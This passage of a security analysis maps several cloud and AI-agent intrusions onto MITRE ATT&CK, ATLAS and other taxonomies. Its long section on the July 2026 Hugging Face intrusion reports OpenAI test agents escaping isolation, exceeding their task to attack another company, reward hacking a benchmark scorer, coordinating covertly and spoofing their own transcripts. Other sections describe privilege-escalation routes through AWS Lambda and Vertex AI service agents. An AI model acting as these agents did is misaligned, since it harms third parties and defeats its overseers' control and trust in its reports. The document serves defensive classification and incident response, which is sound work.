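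Within six minutes, the attacker had surveyed the account and begun trying roles whose names suggested administrator rights. At eight minutes, they replaced the code of a Lambda function that ran under an administrator role. The new code created an access key for a user called adminGH, who turned out not to be an administrator. The attacker replaced the code again and eventually got an administrator's key. By the eleventh minute, they had also created a new administrator account.

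The function returned the new key in its normal response, so the attacker did not need the victim's systems to connect to an outside server. Every step went through AWS's APIs.

Brucato and Clark write that the attacker failed to take on roles including sysadmin and netadmin, but their timeline and their list of role requests record both as successes. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main route to administrator rights, which went through the Lambda function.

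#### Nineteen principals

Brucato and Clark report that the attacker used 19 unique principals, AWS's term for identities that can make requests. They count five users and 14 role sessions, but the sessions involved only six roles, so the attacker used 11 different users and roles. Investigators still have to connect activity from all 19 principals, and the attacker made that harder by changing IP address with each request.

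Four of the five users already existed, and the attacker took them over by creating new access keys. One had full access to Bedrock. Another had a name that suggested a connection to the victim's Microsoft Azure account, although Brucato and Clark report no activity there.

Brucato and Clark report that the attacker failed to take on roles in some of the victim's other AWS accounts, including the one that manages the whole organisation. The attacker also failed to take on a role called EKS-access, which probably gave access to the victim's Kubernetes clusters, since EKS is Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Using separate accounts therefore seems to have contained the damage even after the attacker became an administrator in one of them.

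Within that account, the attacker collected stored secrets, logs, source code and internal data. They also read the findings of IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that identifies risky access paths so that defenders can close them. An attacker can use the same findings to choose where to go next.

#### Using the victim's models and machines

The attacker then used Bedrock to run models at the victim's expense, which Sysdig calls LLMjacking. They checked that the account was not logging model requests, then sent 13 requests to nine models, including several versions of Claude. For some of the models, they accepted the licence terms on the victim's behalf. This was light use for 53 minutes, so the attacker may only have been testing what worked.

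They also tried five times to rent one of AWS's most powerful machines for AI training, but none was available. They then rented a smaller one at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, spending less than $3. Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the attacker wanted to train a model or resell the computing power. The attack ended when the attacker lost access after one hour and 51 minutes.

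#### How strong is the evidence for a language model?

The best evidence that the attacker used a language model to write scripts comes from mistakes in them. One script was supposed to download training code from an Anthropic repository that does not exist. Language models often invent plausible names like this, and a person would have had little reason to make one up.

The attacker also tried to enter AWS accounts that did not belong to the victim. One account number was a run of ascending digits, and another was a run of descending digits. Brucato and Clark think these were probably hallucinations, but AWS's documentation uses the ascending number as an example, so a careless person could have copied it.

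The code that created the administrator's key had thorough error handling and comments in Serbian. Brucato and Clark consider its style and how quickly the attacker produced it strong signs that a language model wrote it. The speed is weaker evidence than it may seem, because this route to administrator rights was already public and the attacker could have prepared most of the code in advance, then changed only the names. The comments may indicate the attacker's language, since a model tends to write in its user's language, but the attacker could also have asked for Serbian to mislead investigators.

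The attacker named one session "claude-session", perhaps because Claude was helping or because they wanted to use the victim's Claude models.

Together, these signs make it very likely that a language model wrote some of the code. Brucato and Clark also believe that a model made decisions in real time, but this is harder to establish because a person could have pasted error messages into a chatbot and run the code it suggested. Brucato and Clark expect hallucinations to become rarer as attackers' agents improve, which may make a model's work harder to recognise.

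#### Whose agent was it?

The attacker got in with exposed keys and did not hijack any of the victim's agents. They searched the account for Bedrock agents and knowledge bases, but the victim did not use those features. If a language model was involved, the attacker was using it.

The case is still relevant to compromised agents, because an agent that automates work with Bedrock and Lambda might need permissions much like those of the user whose credentials were stolen. An attacker who hijacked such an agent and took its credentials would have the same route to administrator rights. An attacker limited to the agent's tools would have to get the model to make each request, and the tools might not support all of them.

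### Identities that the provider manages

A company can write a narrow role for its own agent, but a managed agent service may supply an identity whose permissions the provider chose. Two groups of researchers found this problem in Google Cloud's Vertex AI, a platform for building and running AI systems. Its Agent Engine runs customers' agents on machines that Google manages. Unless the customer chooses another identity, each agent runs as a service agent, a service account that Google creates to let the service access the customer's resources.

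#### What XM Cyber found

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) describe two attacks they developed at the security company XM Cyber. In the Agent Engine attack, the attacker already has an account in the victim's project with permission to update agents (aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update). The attacker adds malicious code to one of an agent's tools. When someone next uses the tool, the code runs on the agent's machine and gets the service agent's token from the metadata service.

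The service agent had more permissions than the attacker started with. By default, it could read users' chat sessions and the agent's memories, and list and read the project's storage buckets and the files in them. The attacker could therefore use permission to update one agent to access data from the whole project.

The second attack involves Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads large AI workloads across several machines. The read-only Vertex AI Viewer role includes permission to view these groups of machines (aiplatform.persistentResources.get and list). Shparaga and Hasson found that users with this role could open a command line in Google's web console with full control of the main machine. They could then get the token of the Custom Code Service Agent, a different identity, and use it to read and write storage, logs and data in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service.

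The Custom Code Service Agent's role also included permission to create tokens for other service accounts, which could have started a role chain. Shparaga and Hasson could not use this permission because the stolen token had a limited scope. A scope restricts which APIs a token works with, whatever the role permits.

Google told the researchers that both services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether to make a change. The defaults were still in place when the researchers published their findings on 15 January 2026.

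#### What Unit 42 found

Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes building a malicious agent and deploying it on Agent Engine. The researchers obtained credentials for the same service agent as in XM Cyber's first attack and found that it had the same four storage permissions, which let them list and read every bucket and file in the customer's project. The two reports agree, so this finding is fairly reliable.

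The credentials also worked in parts of Google's own infrastructure. Unit 42 downloaded private container images that form the core of the service and found files containing the names of internal projects and storage buckets. They tried to open one restricted bucket but could not.

The token's scopes, which customers could not edit, included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The scopes alone did not give Unit 42 access to anyone's email, because the service agent also needs separate permissions that Google does not grant by default. An administrator would have to grant those permissions first.

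XM Cyber's attacker needed permission to update an agent, and Unit 42 deployed its own. Neither team hijacked a working agent through prompt injection. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an incident-monitor entry dated 31 March, refers to this research, though readers could think it means criminals had used the weakness. Prompt injection might have the same result if the agent already has a tool that can run code or contact the metadata service. An agent with only a ticket tool would be much harder to use in this way.

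#### What Google changed

Unit 42 reports that Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. Google also changed the agent deployment process, so Unit 42's demonstration code may no longer work. Google recommends that customers replace the default identity with their own service account and give it only the permissions the agent needs. According to Unit 42, Google also confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the production images that customers share.

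Customers can use these measures to avoid the problem, but Unit 42 does not report that Google removed the broad storage permissions from the default identity. If the shop moved its ticket agent to Agent Engine without choosing its own service account, the agent might be able to read every file in the project, including many unrelated to checkout logs. Administrators should check which identity their agents use and what that identity's role currently allows.

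### A route through the container registry

An attacker can also enter an AI system through containers that the system will run later. A container registry stores images, the packaged files from which a cluster starts containers. MITRE D3FEND's *Container Registry* gives the definition of the matching ATLAS technique (AML.T0010.004). The attacker replaces an image in the registry but keeps its name, and people or automated pipelines then download it as usual. The replacement may contain an AI model the attacker has altered.

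ATLAS case study AML.CS0028, from the security company Trend Micro, describes this route. Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 container registries open to the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders add or replace images, and the researchers found 1,453 AI models in the registries. The 70% figure covers only exposed registries, so it is not an estimate for registries in general.

Trend Micro's announcement is unclear about whether anyone carried out the attack. It describes the case study as based on a "real-world scenario" in one place and a real-world data poisoning attack in another. PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record, classifies the case study as an Exercise. The exposed registries were real, but the case study describes what an attacker could do with them and is not evidence that criminals poisoned a model.

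The date in the record is also confusing. PromptRiskDB lists it as 26 September 2023, but Trend Micro says 8,000 is double the number of exposed registries observed in 2023, so the 8,000 figure probably comes from later research.

The case study does not involve a hijacked agent, but an agent that builds software may have permission to write to its company's registry. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace an image that another team uses, and the altered container would then run with that team's cloud role. The attacker would move between systems without needing a network connection between them.

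### Cloud actions in ATT&CK and ATLAS

The table below matches the actions in these cases to both catalogues, using version 2026.07 of ATLAS. A dash means ATLAS has no close match among its techniques for discovery, credential access, privilege escalation and lateral movement. Most dashes mark actions involving roles and accounts, so an investigator who used only ATLAS would have no precise label for a role chain.

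Cloud Service Discovery keeps its name and number in version 20 of ATT&CK, where its examples include the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE has since released version 20.1. The other ATT&CK names and numbers in the table predate version 20.

| Cloud action | ATT&CK entry | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which cloud services an organisation uses | Cloud Service Discovery (T1526) | Cloud Service Discovery (AML.T0075) |
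| List machines, databases and storage buckets | Cloud Infrastructure Discovery (T1580) | – |
| Collect access keys left in stored files | Unsecured Credentials: Credentials In Files (T1552.001) | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) |
| Get a role's temporary credentials from the metadata service | Unsecured Credentials: Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) |
| Use a stolen cloud identity | Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) |
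| Present a stolen token to another service | Use Alternate Authentication Material: Application Access Token (T1550.001) | Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) |
| Take on another role or impersonate another account | Temporary Elevated Cloud Access (T1548.005) | – |
| Run code in a cloud function to use its role | Serverless Execution (T1648) | – |
| Create new access keys for an existing user | Additional Cloud Credentials (T1098.001) | – |
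| Give an account administrator rights | Additional Cloud Roles (T1098.003) | – |
| Run hosted models at the victim's expense | Resource Hijacking: Cloud Service Hijacking (T1496.004) | No exact match; the AI Model Access tactic is closest |
| Replace an image in a container registry | Implant Internal Image (T1525) | Container Registry (AML.T0010.004) |

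## How well do the catalogues describe the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went from one uploaded dataset to several Kubernetes clusters over a weekend, so the intrusion is a good test of whether MITRE's catalogues can describe an attack from beginning to end.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and a forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI released a technical report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same month and is based on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a research institute that measures what AI models can do,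 and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems, while OpenAI and the outside investigators could also read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its conduct looked, but its account matches Hugging Face's on the main steps.

### From one dataset to several clusters

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around controls the company had designed to isolate them from the internet. Agents in several test runs then inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets or solutions relevant to their tasks.

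On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on an improvised message board for other agents. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers open datasets to process them. The dataset made a processing worker, a program in a Kubernetes pod, return files from its own container, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

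The agents could now read from the worker but had not yet run anything on it. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, they used another weakness in the same pipeline to run their first command there. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. An agent also installed a small control script, which fetched instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there.

One agent used a worker's Kubernetes access to enter a more privileged workload, and from there took full control of the node. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's service account token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, then used that secret to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. OpenAI describes this access as both "administrator-equivalent" and "read-only", so it is unclear whether the agent could have changed anything with it. But early on 12 July, agents created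 a privileged pod with access to the host's files in one connected cluster, and another pod in a second. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one worker pod to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Some routes failed. One agent with a node's temporary credentials requested Kubernetes secrets, but Hugging Face's systems refused. The agents got further with a pod's service account than with the credentials of the node running the pod.

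By 13 July, the agents had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network (VPN), cloud accounts and messaging platform, and had downloaded four private code repositories. One agent changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request to merge the change. This set off an automated workflow, but the change never reached production. Elastic reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to security challenges, in five datasets.

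Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise. It then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, which it ran on its own machines.

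OpenAI found out later. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led it to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials.

### Why the figures and dates differ

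Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 attacker actions, which is the best-known figure. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline as grouping them into about 6,280 clusters (groups of actions, not Kubernetes clusters). Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The company's July disclosure mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events and, more loosely, "tens of thousands" of actions.

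The count includes actions outside Hugging Face. SC Media reports that the company compiled it from its own logs and those of an outside code sandbox, which the agents had taken over as a base. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article on an Italian technology site, the agents carried out 4,914 of the actions, more than a quarter of the total, on 9 and 10 July, before any Hugging Face worker had returned a file to them. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most actions achieved nothing.

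METR counted agents instead of actions. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that investigators found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face directly. Each agent was a separate run in its own sandbox. Hugging Face's early accounts describe a single agent or agent system, probably because so many runs reached it through the same few channels. Dividing 17,600 actions by 700 agents would not give a meaningful average, because the two figures come from different records and nobody recovered every action.

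The start dates differ because the accounts describe the beginnings of different things.

| Start date | What happened on that date | Where the date appears |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over a shared service inside OpenAI | The investigation's stated scope |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after an outage | Greenblatt's summary of the investigation |
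| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet | OpenAI's technical report |
| 9 July | The earliest action that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face's timeline |
| 11 July | A Hugging Face worker first returned data to the agents | OpenAI's technical report |

Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* describes an intrusion of two and a half days, while SC Media describes a campaign of about 108 hours, because the two figures start at different events. The shorter one starts when the worker first returned data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and ends with the last recovered action at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours later. The longer one starts with the first recovered action on 9 July, when the agents were still outside Hugging Face.

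### The stages in ATT&CK and ATLAS

Elastic published a list of ATT&CK and ATLAS entries for the intrusion but did not assign them to stages. In the table below, a dagger (†) marks entries from that list. The division into stages and the other entries are an unofficial reading of MITRE's definitions. The ATT&CK names and numbers predate version 20, and the ATLAS ones come from version 2026.07 or earlier.

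| What happened | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found users' credentials in a public dataset and used them | Gather Victim Identity Information: Credentials (T1589.001); Valid Accounts (T1078)† | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) |
| A malicious dataset reached a processing worker | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190)† | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002)†; Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) |
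| The worker returned files that contained credentials | Unsecured Credentials (T1552)† | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055)† |
| Agents ran commands on workers | Command and Scripting Interpreter: Unix Shell (T1059.004)† | Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) |
| Orders and results passed through a public dataset | Application Layer Protocol (T1071)†; Web Service: Bidirectional Communication (T1102.002) | No good fit; AI Service API (AML.T0096) is closest |
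| An agent went from a worker to control of its node | Escape to Host (T1611) | Escape to Host (AML.T0105) |
| Agents collected cloud credentials and Kubernetes secrets | Unsecured Credentials: Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) and Container API (T1552.007) | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055)† |
| An agent listed the clusters it could reach | Container and Resource Discovery (T1613)† | No fit |
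| Agents entered other clusters | Remote Services (T1021)†; Application Access Token (T1550.001) | Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) |
| An agent created a privileged pod in another cluster | Deploy Container (T1610); Escape to Host (T1611) | Escape to Host (AML.T0105) |
| Agents connected an outside machine to the VPN | External Remote Services (T1133) | No fit |
| Agents copied private data and stored it in public datasets | Data from Information Repositories (T1213); Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) |
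| An agent changed a private code repository and set off its automated workflow | Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677) | No fit |
| Agents shared credentials, tools and results with one another | No fit | No fit |
| Agents broke in to do better on a test | No fit | No fit |

ATT&CK has an entry for everything the agents did to Hugging Face's infrastructure. Akamai divides the attack into seven steps and writes that each already had a MITRE technique number, which the table supports.

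ATLAS adds surprisingly little, considering that AI agents attacked an AI company. Its agent techniques mostly describe how an attacker uses or deceives the victim's agents, and Hugging Face's workers were conventional data-processing programs. Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) doesn't fit either, because the agents sent commands from outside Hugging Face's systems and the control script on the workers was also conventional, going by OpenAI's description.

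Elastic's choice of AML.T0010.002 for the dataset is defensible, because the malicious content arrived as data on an AI platform. But the label could mislead an investigator, because supply chain compromise usually means tampering with something the victim depends on. Here the agents uploaded their own dataset and exploited the software that opened it. Hugging Face checked its software supply chain (its container images and published packages) and found it clean. AML.T0049 describes the weakness better and has a counterpart in ATT&CK.

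For remote control, Elastic's T1071 covers malicious traffic that uses ordinary application protocols, such as web protocols. T1102.002 is more specific and covers attackers who send commands and receive results through a legitimate web service. The distinction matters because a Hugging Face worker that contacts a Hugging Face dataset may look entirely normal.

### An intrusion without an outside adversary

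Both catalogues sort behaviour by the adversary's aims, which works well enough for most single steps. For example, reading a stored secret is a way to obtain a credential, whoever or whatever does it. Identifying the adversary in the intrusion as a whole is harder.

No outsider had hijacked the agents, but they were not doing what OpenAI wanted, since it had asked them only to solve hacking exercises. OpenAI calls their actions unintended and attributes them to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that such behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident.

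Elastic used the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim, so it had to name an adversary. It chose OpenAI's models, and it counted OpenAI as a victim alongside Hugging Face because the agents had exploited OpenAI's infrastructure too. This fits the technical events, but someone who saw only the diagram could easily think that the models had planned on their own to attack both companies.

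The message board complicates classification further. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the reasons some agents departed from their tasks. An agent that changes course after reading such a message behaves much like one that follows an indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), but these messages came from other OpenAI agents working on their own exercises. An investigator who saw only a message and its effect might reasonably start looking for a nonexistent attacker.

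The accounts also disagree about what the agents were after. Hugging Face inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the full investigation, reports that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days working on ways to trick the scorer, the program that marks answers, into accepting it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents carried out the attack to understand how the scorer worked.

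The investigators' account is probably closer to the truth, because they could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face could not. It also explains why the agents kept going after they had found a way to cheat. But the same noze article reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' records of their own work were sometimes false. With about 700 agents, there may also have been more than one motive.

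Doubts about the agent's aims can affect how analysts classify a single event. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the action. An analyst might classify an attempt to delete a server under Impact, ATT&CK's tactic for damage and disruption. But if the agent simulated the deletion to find out what it had permission to do, Discovery is a better description, even though the logged request would differ by only one setting.

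Hugging Face's first disclosure described separating real impact from "decoy activity", which suggests that the attacker was trying to mislead investigators. Elastic reports that Hugging Face's responders later noted other oddities, including malformed commands and repeats of actions that had already succeeded. Some of the apparent decoy activity may therefore have come from parallel agents repeating one another's work, or from an agent that had lost track of what it had already done.

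MITRE would face a related problem if it used the intrusion as evidence in ATLAS. The Incident label would fit, since it does not require criminal intent, but the maturity ratings are harder to apply. A Realized rating requires a threat actor, and it is unclear whether agents taking a test count as one. A Demonstrated rating covers authorised exercises and demonstrations, but Hugging Face had not authorised the intrusion. If MITRE held to the threat-actor requirement, the Escape to Host technique could keep its Demonstrated rating even though agents had taken control of a production node at an AI company.

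### Hundreds of agents, one list of techniques

MITRE defines techniques one at a time, so the table would look much the same if one person had carried out the intrusion. Running code on 41 workers takes up one row, the same as running it on one worker. SC Media describes 544 objects that agents stored in two public repositories over eight and a half hours, including four distinct systems for remote control. All four systems share one row in the table. The SC Media article is a sponsored piece by a security vendor, but it draws on files the vendor collected independently.

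The agents also divided the work, which makes it difficult to assign techniques to any one of them. On 11 July, one agent confirmed that it could make a worker run a command but did not do so. Soon afterwards, another agent used the same weakness to run one. That evening, a different test run read four files that other agents had already put in a public dataset, containing results from the compromised workers. It did not access Hugging Face's production systems. Taken alone, its behaviour amounts to downloading public files, although the files contained stolen data and the run was benefiting from an intrusion in progress.

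Human criminals also divide up work, and ATT&CK can describe this through its group and campaign entries. A campaign entry collects related activity over a period and does not require MITRE to identify who was behind it. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably fit best in ATT&CK as a campaign.

A campaign entry would still leave out how the cooperation arose. In MITRE's usage, a campaign has common targets and objectives, which normally means that people planned it. OpenAI had given each agent a separate exercise and had not intended the agents to communicate, but they developed rules on the message board for addressing messages, sharing tools and resolving conflicts between their actions. Many of them were stuck on their exercises. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, and OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board were among those 198.

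Cooperation also continued after individual agents had finished. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that agents justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents for the "collective" and passed their work to two later generations. In one example OpenAI describes from its own systems, agents running on a different model found key material on 19 July that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used it to regain administrator access. ATT&CK's Persistence tactic covers an adversary who keeps access to a system, but fits poorly when one agent leaves the means of access behind and an unrelated agent happens to find it.

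An incident report can cover some of this in prose. Alongside the techniques, it could give the number of agents, the time between the main steps, and what the agents passed to one another. Without those details, a reader of the table would not learn that the agents went from running a first command to reaching several clusters in under 13 hours, which matters a great deal to a company whose security staff don't work weekends.

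### Mapping behaviour without settling the motive

Defenders can do most of their work without knowing whether the agents were after solutions or a scorer, because the infrastructure responded the same way in either case. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but not its techniques. According to it, once the agents could run code, they extended their access mainly by using stolen service credentials.

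Hugging Face's response is strong evidence for this view. By 16 July, the company had closed the paths through which the dataset ran code, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced stolen credentials. It did not yet know which model had driven the attack, who had been running the model or why. Elastic likewise matched its detection rules to the published behaviour without first deciding what the agents' goals were.

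OpenAI's handling of an earlier alert shows the danger of considering intent first. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the company's research network. ATT&CK calls this Network Service Discovery (T1046), and from an unknown outsider it would have looked like the start of an attack. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

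OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. They may have taken the activity less seriously because they knew it came from a hacking test, even though the agents had already gone beyond the test. If the responders had first recorded what the agents could reach and change, they would have had grounds to stop the run before deciding whether anyone meant harm.

Motive still matters for some decisions. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which needs to know whether there is a suspect. Knowing the motive can also help investigators decide where to look, and Elastic notes that the agents' searches contained references to the benchmark. In this case, the motive also determined who had to make the lasting repairs. Hugging Face could fix its dataset pipeline and narrow its service accounts' permissions, but only OpenAI could change how it trained and tested the agents.

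## How do the other taxonomies differ, and what do they all leave out?

ATT&CK and ATLAS classify an attack by what the attacker does. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications instead lists risks in how people build and run agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO divides an AI system into layers. Microsoft's threat matrix for Kubernetes also covers attackers' behaviour, but only in one kind of infrastructure. Which taxonomy is most useful depends on the job, since an engineer redesigning the online shop's ticket agent needs different information from an analyst searching its logs.

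### One stolen password in five taxonomies

Suppose the shop's hijacked agent uses its cluster tool to read a password stored as a Kubernetes secret. All five taxonomies have a category for this event. The ATT&CK name in the table predates version 20.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Label for the event | What a defender learns from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attackers' behaviour against AI systems | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | The attacker worked through the agent's tools, so the record of tool calls is worth checking |
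| ATT&CK | Attackers' behaviour in computer systems generally | Unsecured Credentials: Container API (T1552.007) | The API server's log should show a request for the secret |
| OWASP agentic list | Risks in agent applications | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Several design decisions made the theft possible |
| MAESTRO | Layers of an AI system | Agent Frameworks, then Deployment and Infrastructure | The team that runs the agent and the team that runs the cluster both have work to do |
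| Microsoft's Kubernetes matrix | Attackers' behaviour in a cluster | List Kubernetes secrets, under Credential Access | The agent's service account can read secrets |

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. They are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents.

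The password theft counts as goal hijack because a stranger's text redirected the agent. It also counts as tool misuse, because the agent did the harm with a legitimate tool, and as privilege abuse, because the agent's account could read passwords it didn't need. The shop could fix any one of these faults without fixing the others. If it listed only goal hijack in its incident report, it might spend its whole budget on filtering tickets and never look at the account.

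Two of OWASP's entries cover cases that MITRE's catalogues handle poorly. "Insecure inter-agent communication" would include a false order from the ticket agent to a deployment agent. "Rogue agents" covers agents that depart from their intended purpose, so an analyst could file the Hugging Face intrusion there without naming an outside adversary. But the "rogue agents" label is so broad that an investigator would not know which log entry to look for.

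The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO in February 2025. Its seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. A team lists the threats to each layer, then looks for attacks that cross between layers. Listing threats by layer helps assign responsibility, because different people usually run the agent framework and the cluster.

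However, MAESTRO's layers are too coarse to follow an attacker through a cluster. Pods, nodes, the API server and cloud roles would all fall under deployment and infrastructure, so the agents that spread through Hugging Face's clusters would have stayed almost entirely within that layer.

Microsoft's matrix, by contrast, covers only Kubernetes techniques and leaves out the model and the hostile ticket. A cluster administrator can therefore work through it without sorting out which entries apply. It follows ATT&CK's arrangement of tactics and techniques, and first appeared in April 2020, about a year before MITRE created ATT&CK's entry for Escape to Host.

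If a criminal had used a stolen token and typed the request for the password by hand, the ATT&CK and Microsoft labels would be the same, but the ATLAS label and OWASP's goal hijack would no longer apply. A company therefore can't learn how often outsiders hijack its agents by counting ATT&CK techniques. It also needs the ATLAS or OWASP label, which someone can assign only after reading the agent's input.

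Even the ATLAS label fits only loosely. MITRE lists document stores, code repositories, email, chat services and note-taking programs as examples of where an agent's tools might find credentials. It doesn't list a cluster's secrets, so the match relies on the entry's general wording.

### Testing the claimed gaps in ATLAS

Critics often say ATLAS lacks something that the owner of a cloud-native agent would need. These claims go out of date quickly because MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. The table compares several of them with version 2026.07. The first three come from a Cloud Security Alliance draft dated March 2026. The others come from *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, an undated guide by Arpashree on the website of Akto, which sells security software for agents.

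| Claim | What the July 2026 file contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS has no Lateral Movement tactic | AML.TA0015, created on 27 October 2025 | Out of date |
| ATLAS has no Command and Control tactic | AML.TA0014, created on 11 April 2024 | Wrong when the draft appeared |
| AML.T0090 to AML.T0095 are available for new techniques | Six techniques, created between 27 October and 5 November 2025 | Out of date |
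| MITRE made Command and Control a tactic in November 2025 | The same creation date of 11 April 2024 | Wrong |
| Every technique traces to something that happened | Several techniques rated only Feasible | Wrong |
| No technique has MCP in its name | None among AML.T0079 to AML.T0115, though several descriptions mention MCP | Apparently right |

The draft's counts for "v5.x" of ATLAS match those MITRE gave for version 5.0.0, so the draft is probably based on that release. This would explain the first error, since MITRE added Lateral Movement later, but not the second, because version 5.0.0 already had Command and Control.

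The numbering error could cause the most trouble in practice. The draft proposes new techniques under numbers that MITRE had already assigned. For example, AML.T0090 is OS Credential Dumping in ATLAS, and AML.T0093 is the prompt infiltration technique that covers the shop's hostile ticket. If a security team labelled its detection rules with the draft's numbers, anyone who looked up those numbers in ATLAS would find an unrelated attack.

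Anyone who relied on version 5.0.0 would also miss the agent techniques that MITRE added over the following winter, before the draft's date.

The earlier comparisons with the Hugging Face and AWS intrusions showed that ATLAS has no close match for listing a cluster's resources or for taking on one cloud role after another. ATT&CK covers both, so these gaps matter only to a team that uses ATLAS alone. A more serious gap concerns false instructions sent from one agent to another, because an analyst would struggle to find an exact entry for them in either catalogue.

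Another entry in the file, Local AI Agent (AML.T0112.000), comes close to describing what an attacker gains by hijacking an agent. MITRE notes there that someone who controls an agent's behaviour effectively has the agent's access. But MITRE wrote this about agents on a person's computer, such as AI-driven browsers, and the worst outcome it describes is complete control of that machine. An agent in a pod may have very little access to its own machine but a great deal to the cluster and the cloud account.

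### Does ATLAS need techniques named for MCP?

Arpashree argues that the lack of an MCP technique matters because teams have to fit attacks on MCP servers into broader categories. The guide gives three examples, and ATLAS covers them to different degrees.

MITRE's entry for AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) is a good match for tool poisoning through a compromised MCP connection. It mentions MCP only in its description, which explicitly includes MCP servers among the affected tools. One of its sub-techniques covers a compromised tool that returns hostile text. The entry for supply-chain attacks on agent tools (AML.T0010.005) also cites the malicious MCP email tool that Koi reported.

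Exploiting an MCP server matches only a general technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049), which an analyst could use for a flaw in an internet-facing server. That label is harder to apply to the servers Microsoft found without any authentication, because an attacker who connects and calls a tool has not exploited a software flaw in the usual sense.

The last example, "unauthorized MCP server discovery", could mean two things. If an attacker is looking for a company's MCP servers, Active Scanning (AML.T0006) covers the search, and AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0002.002) covers collecting MCP settings files that someone left public. If a company is looking for servers its employees installed without permission, the task is defensive and doesn't belong in a catalogue of attacks.

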